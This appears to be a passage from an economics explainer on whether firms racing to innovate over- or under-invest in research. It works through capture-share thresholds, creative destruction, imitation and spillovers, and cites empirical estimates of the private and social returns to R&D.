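The left side is the profit that a firm's rivals together expect per year of racing, which they lose when the firm succeeds and the race ends. The right side is a year's interest on the value that goes to outsiders, which measures what they lose from a year's delay. If the discovery would benefit outsiders by a constant amount every year forever, r(W − V) equals that amount. Business stealing therefore wins when rivals lose more per year from the end of the race than outsiders gain.

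With one firm, the left side is zero, so the firm under-invests whenever outsiders benefit. With several firms and no outside benefit, the right side is zero, so they over-invest as long as each rival still expects a profit. This agrees with Loury and Whitmeyer.

### When 22% is enough

Suppose n = 3 firms race for a prize of $100 million and the interest rate r is 10%. Running at speed h costs a firm c(h) = kh²/2 million dollars a year, with k = 274.5. If each firm runs at a speed of 0.3, it pays $12.35 million a year and has an expected yearly prize of 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million, a difference of $17.65 million. The present value of staying in the race is this difference divided by r + nh. Since r + nh = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the present value is also $17.65 million.

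One more unit of speed costs 274.5 × 0.3 = $82.35 million a year, which equals the prize minus the value of staying in the race, so no firm wants to change its speed.

Any firm's two rivals together expect 2 × $17.65 million = $35.3 million per year of racing. A year's delay would cost outsiders the same amount if their benefit were $353 million, since 10% of that is $35.3 million. The social value would then be $453 million, and the $100 million prize would be about 22% of it. The three firms over-invest if they capture more than about 22% of the social value and under-invest if they capture less.

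Now let the prize be $1 billion, with the same three firms and the same cost curve.

| | Smaller race | Larger race |
|---|---|---|
| Prize, $ million | 100 | 1,000 |
| Speed of each firm | 0.30 | 2.92 |
| Average wait for the discovery | 13 months | 6 weeks |
| Running cost of each firm, $ million a year | 12 | 1,174 |
| Profit each rival expects per year of racing, $ million | 18 | 1,751 |
| Social value at which the firms' speed is optimal, $ million | 453 | 36,000 |
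| Capture share above which firms over-invest | 22% | 2.8% |

Speed can exceed one because h is a rate. A firm working alone at a speed of 2.92 would finish in about four months on average.

The same capture share can now lead to too little research in one race and too much in the other. Suppose the firms capture 10% in both. In the smaller race the social value is $1 billion, and the planner would choose a speed of 0.46 instead of 0.30, shortening the average wait from 13 months to about 9. In the larger race the social value is $10 billion, and the planner would choose 1.53 instead of 2.92, lengthening the wait from 6 weeks to 11. (Nordhaus's 2.2% is not comparable with these thresholds, since it is net of innovators' costs.)

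The threshold falls because the discovery in the larger race is coming soon anyway. When a firm succeeds in the smaller race, outsiders receive their benefit immediately instead of after a wait of uncertain length, and avoiding that wait is worth 10% of the benefit to them. In the larger race, the wait would have been so short that avoiding it is worth only 1.1%. But the two rivals lose a similar share of the prize in both races, 35% in the smaller and 39% in the larger.

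A larger prize has this effect only if it makes the firms faster. Suppose speed were much harder to buy, so that 10% more spending made a firm only about 2.4% faster, and the firms in the smaller race still settled at a speed of 0.3. Their threshold would be 17%. Multiplying the prize by ten would only about double their speed, to 0.64, and the threshold would fall to 8.7%. The result also doesn't apply when the social value grows but the prize stays the same. Firms then go no faster than before, and under-investment becomes more likely.

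The threshold also shows only whether the firms move too fast or too slowly, not how much society loses. In the larger race with a 10% capture share, the firms' excessive speed costs society about $91 million, or 1% of the $9.6 billion that the planner could achieve. If the firms captured the entire value and the prize were still $1 billion, the loss would be about a third of what the planner could then achieve.

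### How much depends on the cost curve

The curve c(h) = kh²/2 means that doubling a firm's speed quadruples its running cost, so 10% more spending makes the firm about 5% faster. Economists have similarly estimated that 10% more research spending brings at least about 5% more inventions, according to Denicolò (2007), in *Do patents over-compensate innovators?*.

The 22% threshold would be much higher if a firm's speed responded more strongly to spending. If 10% more spending made a firm 8% faster, and the firms in the smaller race again settled at 0.3, each would spend $22 million a year instead of $12 million. Each rival's expected profit would then be only $8 million per year of racing, and firms would over-invest only if they captured more than 39% of the social value.

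Higher spending makes over-investment less likely because a rival that was about to spend most of its expected winnings on research loses little when someone else wins, since it no longer has to pay for that research. If competition had removed all of the rivals' expected profit, the left side of the condition would be zero and any outside benefit would mean under-investment in speed, though there could still be too many firms in the race.

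The threshold also depends on the interest rate. With the same $100 million prize and the original cost curve, lowering the rate from 10% to 5% hardly changes the firms' speed but reduces the threshold from 22% to about 12%. It falls because outsiders who discount the future less lose a smaller fraction of their benefit when it arrives late.

### How much depends on the number of firms

All these figures are for a given number of firms. When there are more firms, more rivals lose from each success and the discovery comes sooner. With the $100 million prize and the original cost curve, the threshold falls quickly as n rises.

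| Number of firms | Speed of each firm | Capture share above which firms over-invest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 6% |

The planner in this comparison must use the same number of laboratories as the market. If laboratories cost nothing to set up, the planner would do better with many small ones. Three laboratories with a speed of 0.3 each cost $37 million a year, while nine with a speed of 0.1 each would have the same combined speed and cost $12 million. Lee and Wilde avoid this problem by making each firm pay a fixed cost to enter.

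With such a cost, too many firms can enter even when each one works at the optimal speed. Suppose the social value is $453 million, which leads three firms to choose that speed. A fourth firm could expect a profit of $13.1 million before paying to set up its laboratory. After all four had adjusted their speeds, society would gain only $8.9 million from the fourth firm's entry, also before the set-up cost, because much of that firm's profit would come from the other three. If a laboratory costs $11 million to set up, the fourth firm enters and society loses about $2 million.

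The model also assumes that firms learn nothing from one another. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Supplement to “Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry”*, analyse a patent race in which each firm's chance of success rises with its rivals' research as well as its own. A firm's spending therefore also helps its competitors, which brings the discovery forward but makes the firm less likely to win. Both effects make over-investment less likely. Bloom and his co-authors assume that a rival's research still hurts a firm on balance, because it makes the rival more likely to win. They also show that a firm spends more when a rival does, provided the spillovers are not too large.

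A firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of success either. Doraszelski (2003) finds this limit in both Loury's race and Lee and Wilde's. It keeps the condition simple, because no firm has a reason to change its speed during the race. If knowledge accumulated, leaders and followers would choose different speeds, so a single value of h could not describe them all.

The outside benefit can also be negative, as in the crowded market described earlier, where the prize was $100 million and the social value only $30 million. The right side of the condition is then below zero, so firms over-invest even if a rival expects only to break even.

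### When each discovery replaces the last

Most industries have no final discovery. A firm with the best product earns high profits until another firm brings out a better one. In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1990), Aghion and Howitt studied the whole economy as a series of such races. They published the final version in 1992 and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for it.

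In their model, skilled workers either do research or make goods. A research success raises productivity by some percentage and gives the firm responsible a monopoly until the next success. The monopolist does no research, because a further improvement would bring it only the difference between the new profit and its current profit, whereas an outsider would gain all of the new profit.

The prospect of later innovations reduces research today. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes how a firm invests more when it expects to lead for longer, but more research by everyone shortens the time that any firm leads. The amount of research settles where these effects balance.

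Let L be the number of skilled workers and m the number doing research. Each researcher has a chance λ per year of producing the next innovation. An innovation multiplies productivity by γ, so γ = 1.5 means a 50% improvement. Output of goods is proportional to productivity times (L − m)^α, where α is between zero and one. A monopolist facing the resulting demand charges 1/α times its labour cost.

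When productivity grows at a steady average rate, firms stop hiring researchers when

1 = λ × γ × [(1 − α)/α] × (L − m) / (r + λm).

A planner who wanted the highest present value of output would stop when

1 = λ × (γ − 1) × [1/α] × (L − m) / (r − λm(γ − 1)).

The left side of each equation is the cost of one more researcher, and the right side is what that researcher is expected to bring in, relative to that cost. The two right sides differ in three places.

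| Difference | Firms | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Business stealing | γ | γ − 1 |
| Appropriability | (1 − α)/α | 1/α |
| Knowledge passed on | r + λm | r − λm(γ − 1) |

Business stealing occurs because a new leader collects profit on the whole improved product, though society already had most of that product. If the old product is worth 1 and the new one is 50% better, the firm counts the full 1.5 and the planner counts only the added 0.5. This difference alone makes research three times as attractive to firms as to the planner.

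Appropriability has the opposite effect. If α is one half, the leader's profit is only a quarter of output, and the rest goes to workers and to the firms that use its product. But the monopoly also holds wages to half of what an extra worker would add to output, which makes researchers cheaper to hire. On net, appropriability halves the firms' incentive to do research relative to the planner's.

The third difference is how long the gains from an innovation last. A firm loses its profit when the next innovation arrives, so it discounts future profit at the interest rate plus the chance of being replaced. Society keeps the improvement, because the next innovator starts from the higher level of productivity. The planner therefore discounts future benefits at the interest rate minus the growth rate.

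### How growth can be too fast

Suppose there are 100 skilled workers, α is one half, the interest rate is 9%, and each researcher has a 0.1% chance of success per year. The two equations then give these results for different sizes of improvement.

| Size of each improvement | Researchers hired by firms | Optimal number | Growth with firms' choice | Optimal growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 22 | 0 | 1.0% a year | 0 |
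| 50% | 24 | 20 | 1.2% a year | 1.0% a year |
| 60% | 27 | 50 | 1.6% a year | 3.0% a year |

Growth is too fast in the first two rows because researchers could be making goods now, and the later gains from their research are worth less than the goods society gives up. In the 50% row, business stealing multiplies firms' incentive by 3, incomplete appropriability multiplies it by 0.5, and firms' failure to count the knowledge they pass on multiplies it by 0.68. The product is 1.03, so firms hire slightly too many researchers. In the 60% row, the product is 0.84, so they hire too few.

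The size of the improvement matters much more to the planner than to the firms. Raising it from 45% to 60% increases the new leader's profit by about a tenth, since γ rises from 1.45 to 1.6. Society's gain from each success rises by a third, and later innovators build on that larger gain. Firms therefore hire only a few more researchers, while the planner would hire fifty.

These figures are close to the point where the dominant force changes, so they don't show how much research a real economy should do. *From stagnation to sustained growth* concludes that which force dominates varies between markets and over time. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* fitted a broader model to data and usually found too little research.

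Whether growth is most excessive when improvements are tiny depends on what the old leader can do. The Nobel Prize account suggests that it is, because a product only slightly better than the old one may still earn a large profit. In the table, every improvement is large enough that the new leader can charge the full monopoly price, twice its labour cost, without losing customers to the old product. With α at one half, charging that price requires an improvement of at least 41%.

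If the improvement were only 10%, the old leader could cut its price to cost, and the new leader could then charge no more than 21% above cost. This would make the new leader's profit much smaller, and with it the incentive to displace the old leader. Small improvements are most likely to attract too much research when something prevents this price competition, for instance if the old leader has closed down or customers have little reason to look at prices.

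Firms can also choose what size of improvement to attempt. Suppose one project has a 10% chance per year of raising productivity by 50%, and a harder one has a 7% chance of doubling it. A firm multiplies each chance by the whole new productivity level, gets 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 and 0.07 × 2 = 0.14, and chooses the easier project. The planner counts only the increase, gets 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.07 × 1 = 0.07, and chooses the harder one. Aghion and Howitt found that firms left to themselves tend to make innovations that are too small, which partly offsets their tendency to make too many.

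## What does fast imitation do to the balance?

In the race analysed so far, the losing firms get nothing, but in many industries they can earn a lot by copying the winner. Imitation makes the prize smaller, since the winner has to share the market sooner. It also gives each loser a runner-up payoff, so a firm that wins takes less from its rivals.

Suppose three firms race to invent the product from the earlier example, which costs $20 to make and which a monopolist would sell for $60. If all three sell it and each chooses how much to produce, the price falls to $40 and each firm earns a quarter of the monopoly profit. Suppose also that a permanent monopoly is worth $100 million and that the losers copy the product after three years. At an interest rate of 10%, the winner's three years as the only seller are worth about $26 million, and each firm's profits after that are worth about $18.5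 million. Imitation therefore lowers the prize V from $100 million to about $44 million and raises the runner-up payoff U from zero to about $18.5 million. Winning is now worth only about $26 million more than losing, which is the value of the three-year head start.

The losers gain from copying only if there is still profit to share. If the three firms cut their prices to cost as soon as they all had the product, U would be zero, the prize would be $26 million, and buyers would receive everything else.

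### The condition when losers get something

Each of the n firms again runs at speed h and pays c(h) a year until the race ends. The value to a firm of still being in the race is

Z = (hV + (n − 1)hU − c)/(r + nh).

The new term is (n − 1)hU, the yearly chance that a rival wins multiplied by what the firm would then receive. A firm that wins today gains V but gives up Z, so it stops speeding up when

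c′(h) = V − Z.

The planner's rule is the same as before, except that the social value W now includes the losers' payoffs:

c′(h) = W − n(hW − c)/(r + nh).

The last term is the value of the whole race to society. The firms hold nZ of it and outsiders hold nhS/(r + nh), where S is the outside benefit. Firms over-invest if, at the speed they choose, V − Z is greater than the right side of the planner's rule. Replacing W with V + (n − 1)U + S and cancelling terms gives

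**(n − 1)(Z − U) > S × r/(r + nh).**

The left side is what the rivals together lose when one firm succeeds, since each gives up Z and receives U. The right side is what outsiders gain by having the discovery today instead of waiting for the race to finish. When U is zero, this is the earlier condition in a slightly different form.

If U is at least as large as Z, a firm loses nothing when a rival succeeds. Firms can then over-invest only if the discovery harms outsiders.

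*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2012) showed that earlier models' finding of excessive research depends critically on the winner taking everything. When losers get something, firms still generally miss the optimal effort, but the reasons change with the strength of patent protection. Bloom and colleagues define the prize in their patent race as the winner's profit minus a loser's. This difference also explains most of the firms' speed in the present model. With the cost curve used earlier, three firms run at a speed of 1.79 if the winner gets $1 billion and each loser gets $400 million, and at 1.76 if the winner gets $600 million and the losers get nothing.

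### Small and large prizes

Suppose each loser in the earlier three-firm race for $100 million receives $40 million. The firms slow down from 0.30 to 0.206, which lengthens the average wait from 13 months to 19. Staying in the race is then worth $43.5 million. A firm that loses receives $40 million instead, so it is only $3.5 million worse off.

The two losing firms together lose about $7.1 million. Delay would cost outsiders the same amount if their benefit were $50.7 million. The social value would then be $230.7 million (100 + 80 + 50.7), of which the three firms would keep $180 million, or 78%. They now over-invest only if they capture more than that share.

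The same calculation for a prize ten times larger, with U also ten times larger, gives the right-hand column.

| Capture share above which firms over-invest | Prize of $100 million | Prize of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Losers get nothing | 22% | 2.8% |
| Each loser gets 40% of the prize | 78% | 13% |

Imitation raises the threshold in both columns, but it remains low with the larger prize. The firms there slow down from 2.92 to 1.79, but the discovery still arrives after about ten weeks on average, so outsiders would lose little by waiting. The shorter wait also means that losing costs a firm more of the prize, 11% instead of 3.5% in the smaller race. In the smaller race, a firm that stays in must pay for research for another year and a half, on average, before it learns whether it will get $100 million or $40 million, so it is almost as happy to take the $40 million now.

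If each loser in the smaller race received $50 million, staying in the race would be worth $49.3 million, slightly less than losing, and no capture share could produce over-investment. The threshold is a runner-up payoff of $48.4 million, which is also what the project would be worth to a firm with no rivals. In the larger race, the threshold is $792 million, or 79% of the prize, so copying has to be much more rewarding there to rule out over-investment.

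### How soon rivals copy

The table holds the prize fixed, so it leaves out the first effect of imitation, the loss to the winner. The market in which three sellers each earn a quarter of the monopoly profit includes both effects, because the delay before copying determines both V and U. The delay also determines how much buyers gain. Their yearly surplus is half the monopoly profit while the winner sells alone, and slightly more than the monopoly profit once all three firms are selling.

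The next table divides the speed firms choose by the speed a planner would choose for them, taking the later market as given. A figure of 2 means firms move twice as fast as they should, and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Rivals copy after | Monopoly worth $100 million | Monopoly worth $1 billion | Monopoly worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.9 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 3 years | 0.57 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
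| 1 year | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Without imitation, firms would do too much research to win a monopoly worth $100 million. If rivals can imitate the winner after three years, firms do too little. When the monopoly would be worth $1 billion, they still do too much despite the same threat of imitation. At $10 billion, firms move too fast if rivals need a year to catch up, and too slowly if rivals need only three months. So when the prize is enormous, knowing that imitation is fast isn't enough to tell whether firms do too much research or too little. That depends on how much profit a firm can make before rivals catch up, which depends on both the size of the prize and the length of the delay.

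As in the race without imitation, a larger prize favours over-investment only if it makes the firms faster. If the cost of speed rose in proportion to the prize, the $100 million column in each table would apply to the larger prizes too.

The figures would also change if firms competed harder after copying. Losers would earn less profit, and so would the winner once its head start was over. Being first can also bring lasting advantages, such as customers who don't want to switch, that keep V well above U even after everyone has a similar product.

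### Would anyone still do the research?

Free and immediate copying could give every firm a reason to wait for another to do the work. Reinganum (1982) studied a race with this kind of copying in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*. Firms build up knowledge at a cost until one of them succeeds or they abandon the project at a final date. The first to succeed receives one payoff, and every other firm immediately receives an imitator's payoff, which is no larger.

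A higher payoff for the winner makes every firm work faster, while a higher payoff for imitators makes every firm work more slowly at all times before the final date. But effort doesn't fall to zero even when the two payoffs are equal, because success is uncertain and a firm that leaves the search to others risks them all failing before time runs out. If success were certain, each firm would prefer to let another go first.

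When imitators earn as much as the winner, firms spend most of the available time putting more effort into a discovery they expect to be difficult than into an easy one, because a rival will probably make the easy one for them. Firms work harder on the easy project when the winner earns much more than the imitators.

Imitation can also reverse the effect of adding competitors. Reinganum found, as Lee and Wilde had, that with perfect patents each firm works harder when it has more rivals. With imitation, the effect depends on how profits change as more firms share the market. In her example, the winner earns no more than any other firm, and each of n identical firms earns 4/(n + 1)² of the monopoly profit, which is 44% for two firms, 25% for three and 16% for four. Each additional rival then reduces every firm's effort, and her formula implies that their combined effort falls too. Encouraging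 more laboratories to compete could therefore delay a discovery that is easy to copy.

The firms in Reinganum's model are all alike. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) considers two firms that may differ, where the loser can copy the innovation or buy a licence to use it. Katz and Shapiro found that when the loser benefits from the discovery, the usual conclusions about research races need not hold. An industry leader tends to develop minor innovations, but it develops major ones only if imitation is difficult.

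Licensing affects V and U differently from free copying. A licence fee moves money from the loser to the winner, which makes winning more attractive. If the firms agree on a fee that leaves the loser only slightly better off than it would be without the product, U stays low even though both firms use the discovery. Two industries in which new methods spread equally fast can therefore have very different incentives to race.

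### Learning from rivals during the race

A runner-up receives its payoff after another firm has succeeded, but firms also learn from one another while they are still searching, for instance when researchers change jobs or publish partial results. Michael Spence's *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984) examined such spillovers among firms that do research to lower their production costs. Spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to do research, but they lower the amount the industry must spend to reach a given level of knowledge.

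Suppose three firms each need 30 units of knowledge. Without spillovers, they have to produce 90 units in total. If half of what each firm learns reaches each of the others, each can produce 15 units and receive 7.5 from each rival, for a total of 45. Lower spending therefore doesn't by itself show under-investment, because the industry needs less research. But the firms may still cut their research by more than half, since each pays for all of its own work while each rival gets half of what it learns. Spence argued that subsidies could restore the incentive without losing the savings.

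This assumes that knowledge reaches a rival whether or not the rival does anything. Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm has to do its own research to understand and use what others discover (described in Kassab and Xie, 2025, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*). Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. It gives firms a reason to keep up their research when their rivals' results leak out, because a firm that stops could no longer follow them. It also means that U isn't free, since part of what a loser spent on the race paid for the ability to copy the winner.

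Kassab and Xie tested a race of this kind in a laboratory, with 94 participants in eight sessions. Each participant played ten races against randomly chosen opponents, making 470 races in total. A player needed 16 points to finish, and in each round could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2 units of the experiment's currency, or buy two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each received an extra point from the other's work. The winner collected 20 units and the loser got nothing, while players who tied shared the 20 units. In some races the players started level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead. Half of the races started near zero and the rest closer to the finish.

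According to the theory, two players who are level should both invest at the higher rate until the end. Starting from zero, they finish in six rounds, spend 4.8 units each and together keep 10.4 of the 20 units. If both had invested at the lower rate for eight rounds, they would have kept 16.8. If one player is at least two points ahead, the other should give up at once, which lets the leader finish cheaply.

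The participants followed the general pattern. In the longer races, they invested an average of 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But players who were two points behind often didn't give up, choosing the higher rate 61% of the time. As a result, pairs in the longer races wasted 20% of what they could have earned when one player started two points ahead, although the theory predicts no waste. When they started level, they wasted 27%, less than the predicted 38%. Players wasted less in the shorter races.

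Participants invested 0.81 points more after rounds in which both had received the extra point than after other rounds, allowing for the gap between the two players. That does not establish that spillovers encourage effort, because the extra point appeared only when both players were already investing. Every race also had the same spillover rule, so there were no races without spillovers for comparison. The losers received nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a runner-up payoff. The waste that Kassab and Xie measured is a loss only to the two players, since their race has no buyers who would gain from an earlier discovery.

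Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, link the strength of patent protection to how a leader's research affects a follower. When protection is strong, more research by the leader makes the follower's next dollar less effective, because the leader gains tighter control of the promising line of work. When protection is weak, the leader's results spread and make the follower's next dollar more effective. The usual contest model, in which each player's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort, allows only the first case.

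In their two-player model, expected effort is highest when the leader moderately discourages the follower, at least if the players know each other's costs. Making discoveries easier or harder to keep could therefore raise or lower effort, depending on how much the leader already discourages the follower. The contest has a fixed prize and a single step, so it covers how hard firms compete, but not when the discovery happens or what it is worth to anyone else.

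### When imitators make the next discovery

Imitation can increase what the winner earns, rather than reduce it, when each discovery leads to another. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, studied industries in which every invention builds on the last and different firms pursue different ideas. They argued that patents are less useful in these industries, and that even inventors may earn more when others can copy them.

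Suppose any laboratory that can use the current product has a 70% chance of inventing its successor, and that the whole line of products ends if nobody does. A firm that prevents copying earns $100 million per product and can expect about 3.3 products (1/0.3) before the line ends, for a total of $333 million. If it lets a second firm copy, each firm earns only $40 million per product. But two independent attempts raise the chance of a successor to 91%, so the expected number of products rises to about 11 and each firm can expect to earn $444 million in total. Both totals ignore research costs and interest.

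Buyers gain even more, from lower prices and from the eight additional products. The original inventor could get the same benefit by selling a licence, if the two firms could agree on a fee. The result also depends on the two firms having different ideas. If a second laboratory succeeded or failed at exactly the same projects as the first, the chance of a successor would stay at 70% and the inventor would lose $60 million on each product.

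Bessen and Maskin offered evidence from the US software industry, which moved from copyright towards patents in the late 1980s. They found that firms' research spending fell as patents became more common. But copyright had already protected programs against direct copying, so they were comparing two kinds of protection, and their evidence doesn't show what would happen with none.

A large gap between winning and losing can also reduce what firms share before the race is over. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can make an intermediate breakthrough on the way to the final product and then decide whether to reveal it. Very large rewards for winning lead firms to keep the breakthrough secret. Their rivals then go on working with older methods, so the final discovery may come later even though each firm has more reason to win.

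### Should the winner take all?

Copying the winner is different from making the same discovery independently a little later. A patent stops both, while copyright and trade secrecy stop only copying. Some economists and lawyers would let independent inventors use what they find even if another firm holds the patent. Denicolò and Franzoni (2011), in *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently*, summarise the argument for this proposal, which is that having two or more sellers lowers the price, and this benefit may outweigh the harm from a weaker incentive to invent.

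Supporters can also answer the objection that the second firm would waste money repeating the first firm's work. The patent holder could offer the second firm a licence for slightly less than the cost of repeating the research. The threat of duplication would then lower prices, but firms would seldom duplicate the research.

Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that it is better for the winner to take all in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries. Their model includes two problems with sharing the market. Firms may hold back because coming second is nearly as good as coming first, and they may spend money on repeating a discovery that already exists.

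This conclusion is compatible with the condition for over-investment. A larger share for the losers reduces Z − U and slows the firms down, which helps society only if they were moving too fast. If outsiders receive most of a discovery's value and the race is slow, the firms may not be moving too fast, and giving the losers a share would then hurt society by delaying the discovery further.

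## What have economists measured in existing industries?

Nobody can observe how much research would be best for society, so economists look at how one company's research affects other companies. Business stealing should lower the value of companies that sell to the same customers, while uncaptured benefits should make companies that use similar technology more productive.

Many earlier studies couldn't separate these effects because they added up the research of all the other firms in an industry. That total includes competitors' work that hurts a firm and work that the firm can learn from, so the two effects partly cancel out. Bloom and colleagues distinguished them by measuring how close each pair of firms is in technology and, separately, in the products they sell.

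### Two kinds of closeness

Closeness in technology comes from patents, which fall into 426 classes. If aₖ and bₖ are the shares of two firms' patents in class k, their closeness is

Σ aₖbₖ / √(Σ aₖ² × Σ bₖ²).

Two firms' closeness in technology is 1 if they divide their patents among patent classes in the same way, and 0 if they have no class in common. A firm with half its patents in chips and half in displays has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm that patents only chips. Closeness in products uses the same formula, with each firm's shares of sales in narrowly defined industries instead of its shares of patents.

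Two firms can be close in technology but not in products, or the reverse. The average pair of firms scored 0.038 in technology and 0.015 in products. IBM and Intel scored 0.76 in technology but only 0.01 in products, because IBM mainly sold computers and services while Intel sold chips. Gillette, which owned the battery maker Duracell, competed with Valence Technology, a small company with a new kind of lithium battery. They scored 0.33 in products but only 0.01 in technology, because Gillette's own research was mostly on razors and other personal care products. IBM and Apple were close in both, at 0.64 in technology and 0.65 in products.

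For each firm, Bloom and his co-authors then added up all the other firms' accumulated research in two ways. The first total weights research by closeness in technology and measures the knowledge the firm might learn from. Another firm with $10 billion of accumulated research and a closeness of 0.76 adds $7.6 billion to this total. The second total weights research by closeness in products and measures the research of the firm's competitors.

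The sample had data from 1980 to 2001 on 715 publicly traded US companies, each with at least one patent. In 1995, these companies did about three fifths of US industrial research. The table gives the estimated effects on four outcomes for a firm.

| Outcome for the firm | 10% more research by firms with similar technology | 10% more research by firms with similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Market value relative to capital | +3.7% | −0.8% |
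| Patents, weighted by later citations | +4.6% | No clear effect |
| Productivity | +1.8% | No clear effect |
| Own research relative to sales | No clear effect | +0.8% |

The first three rows match the theory. Research by a competitor makes a firm less valuable because the firm loses customers or has to cut its prices, but it doesn't make the firm worse at inventing or producing things. The theory makes no definite prediction for the last row, since a competitor's research could lead a firm to spend either less or more on its own.

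### Ruling out a common cause

A scientific advance could produce some of the same results without any spillover. If new uses for lasers appear, every laser company may do more research and become more productive, even if none of them learns from another.

Bloom and his co-authors therefore used changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. California introduced a credit of 8% in 1987 and had raised it to 15% by 2000, while Michigan had none. If the credit leads a laser company in California to do more research, that increase was not caused by an advance in lasers, so any gain that follows for a laser company in Michigan is more likely to be a spillover.

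The economists worked out which state research tax credits each firm could use from where the inventors named on its patents lived. The federal credit also varied between firms because it depended on their past research spending. The economists checked whether states raised their credits in response to falling research, and found that a state's earlier research spending did not predict its credit.

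Lucking and colleagues repeated the study with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. When they used the tax credits, the estimated benefit of similar firms' research to a company's market value fell by two thirds, which suggests that common causes had inflated the original estimate. The estimated harm from competitors' research hardly changed. The estimated effect of similar firms' research on productivity, which is the effect that matters for the social return, did not fall.

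### From effects to returns

The 2013 study estimated a social return to research of 55% a year and a private return of 21%. The update by Lucking and colleagues estimated 58% and 14%. Both sets of estimates imply that companies do too little research.

The update's calculation uses three estimates. If a firm accumulates 1% more research, its own output rises by 0.015%. If every firm's research rises by 1%, each firm's output rises by a further 0.231% through what it learns from the others. And if a firm's competitors have 1% more research, the firm's market value falls by 0.086%. The typical firm sold $2.345 of goods a year for each dollar of accumulated research, so

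Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%.

The private return includes sales that the firm takes from its competitors. The social return leaves them out, because one firm's gain is another's loss, but it includes what other firms learn.

The ½ reflects an assumption that half of the competitors' lost value comes from lost sales and half from lower prices. In one standard model of competition, lost sales account for at most half. Even if they accounted for all of the lost value, the private return would be 24%, less than half the social return. The formulas also treat all firms as the same size and equally close to one another.

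About three quarters of the private return in this calculation is business taken from competitors, but the knowledge that other firms gain is worth more than five times as much as that business. Whether an industry does too little research depends on how these two amounts compare, so it can do too little even when most of a company's private return comes from business stealing.

Neither return allows for depreciation. The studies assume that accumulated research loses 15% of its value each year, which would turn the private return of 13.6% into a loss. That return measures output, so it shouldn't be read as the profit companies make on research. The gap between the private and social returns is more informative. It stays at 44 percentage points if private and social depreciation are equal, and widens if social depreciation is slower. Social depreciation is likely to be slower, because research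 loses value to a firm when a competitor takes the profit, but society doesn't lose that value.

The estimates were also fairly stable over time. Using economy-wide data on output and research, Lucking and his co-authors estimated that the social return fell from 64% in 1985 to 61% in 2015, while the private return rose from 15% to 18%. Judging by their effect on market value, knowledge spillovers were about 50% larger in the ten years around the dot-com boom, then returned to their earlier level.

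### The exception of drug companies

Bloom and colleagues estimated returns separately for three industries in an August 2010 draft of their article. In pharmaceuticals, business stealing made up more than 80% of the private return, and the private and social returns were about equal. If these estimates are right, drug companies as a group did roughly the right amount of research.

Part of the explanation may be "me-too" drugs, which copy the effect of a competitor's patented drug with a slightly different molecule. The draft mentions this possibility but notes that nobody had studied it systematically, and that a small change in a molecule can greatly alter its side effects. Strong patents are a less likely explanation. If patents let drug companies keep nearly all the value of their inventions, other firms would gain little from their research, but the draft reports large knowledge spillovers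 in the industry.

The draft's figures for drug companies are provisional. The supplement to the published article still reports substantial business stealing among them, but it omits the 80% figure and separate returns for the industry. The overall returns also changed, from 38% and 20% in the draft to 55% and 21% in the published version.

The supplement's estimates do allow a rough check. For drug companies, the effect of others' knowledge on productivity is 0.98, while half the effect of competitors' research on market value is 0.81. If we put these into the simple formulas, the social return is at most about a fifth higher than the private return. The margins of error are wide, however. The formulas also leave out the supplement's finding that competitors' research lowered drug companies' measured productivity, which would reduce the social return further. (That finding may partly reflect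 lower drug prices, which are a gain to patients.)

Among computer makers, competitors' research also lowered a firm's value, but much less than among drug companies. Among makers of telecommunications equipment, there was no clear sign of business stealing. All three industries spend heavily on research and had knowledge spillovers, so we can't tell from high research spending alone how much of it goes into taking customers from others.

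All these returns measure output, so they leave out much of what buyers gain. If a company sells a drug for $1,000 and the treatment is worth $20,000 to the patient, the sale adds $1,000 to output and the other $19,000 isn't counted. The 2010 draft warns that this gap may be especially important for drugs. *Private and Social Returns to R&D*, by Benmelech, Eberly and colleagues, reports that drug companies do a significant share of US research and aim much of it at diseases of older people. Longer and healthier lives for older people are a benefit, but may not raise measured productivity. There could therefore be too little drug research even if the two measured returns are equal.

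### When a worker changes employers

These studies treat stolen business as a transfer with no net loss to society. Okumura argues that this is a mistake, because the firm that gains a customer usually charges a different markup from the firm that loses one.

Suppose a worker earns $200 a day at a large company that charges 50% above cost, so the worker's daily output sells for $300. A small competitor that charges 20% above cost finds a cheaper way to make its product, expands and hires the worker. The worker's daily output there sells for $240. Buyers valued the lost output at $60 more than the new output, so the move makes society $60 a day worse off, apart from the gain from the cheaper method. If the innovator had the higher markup, the move would make society better off.

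The innovator doesn't earn the $40 difference between the value of the worker's output and the wage either. To sell the extra output, it has to lower its price a little on everything else it sells. A firm that maximises profit expands until this loss equals the profit margin on the next sale, so hiring one more worker leaves its profit unchanged. A small firm therefore gains from the innovation almost entirely by saving money on what it already produces.

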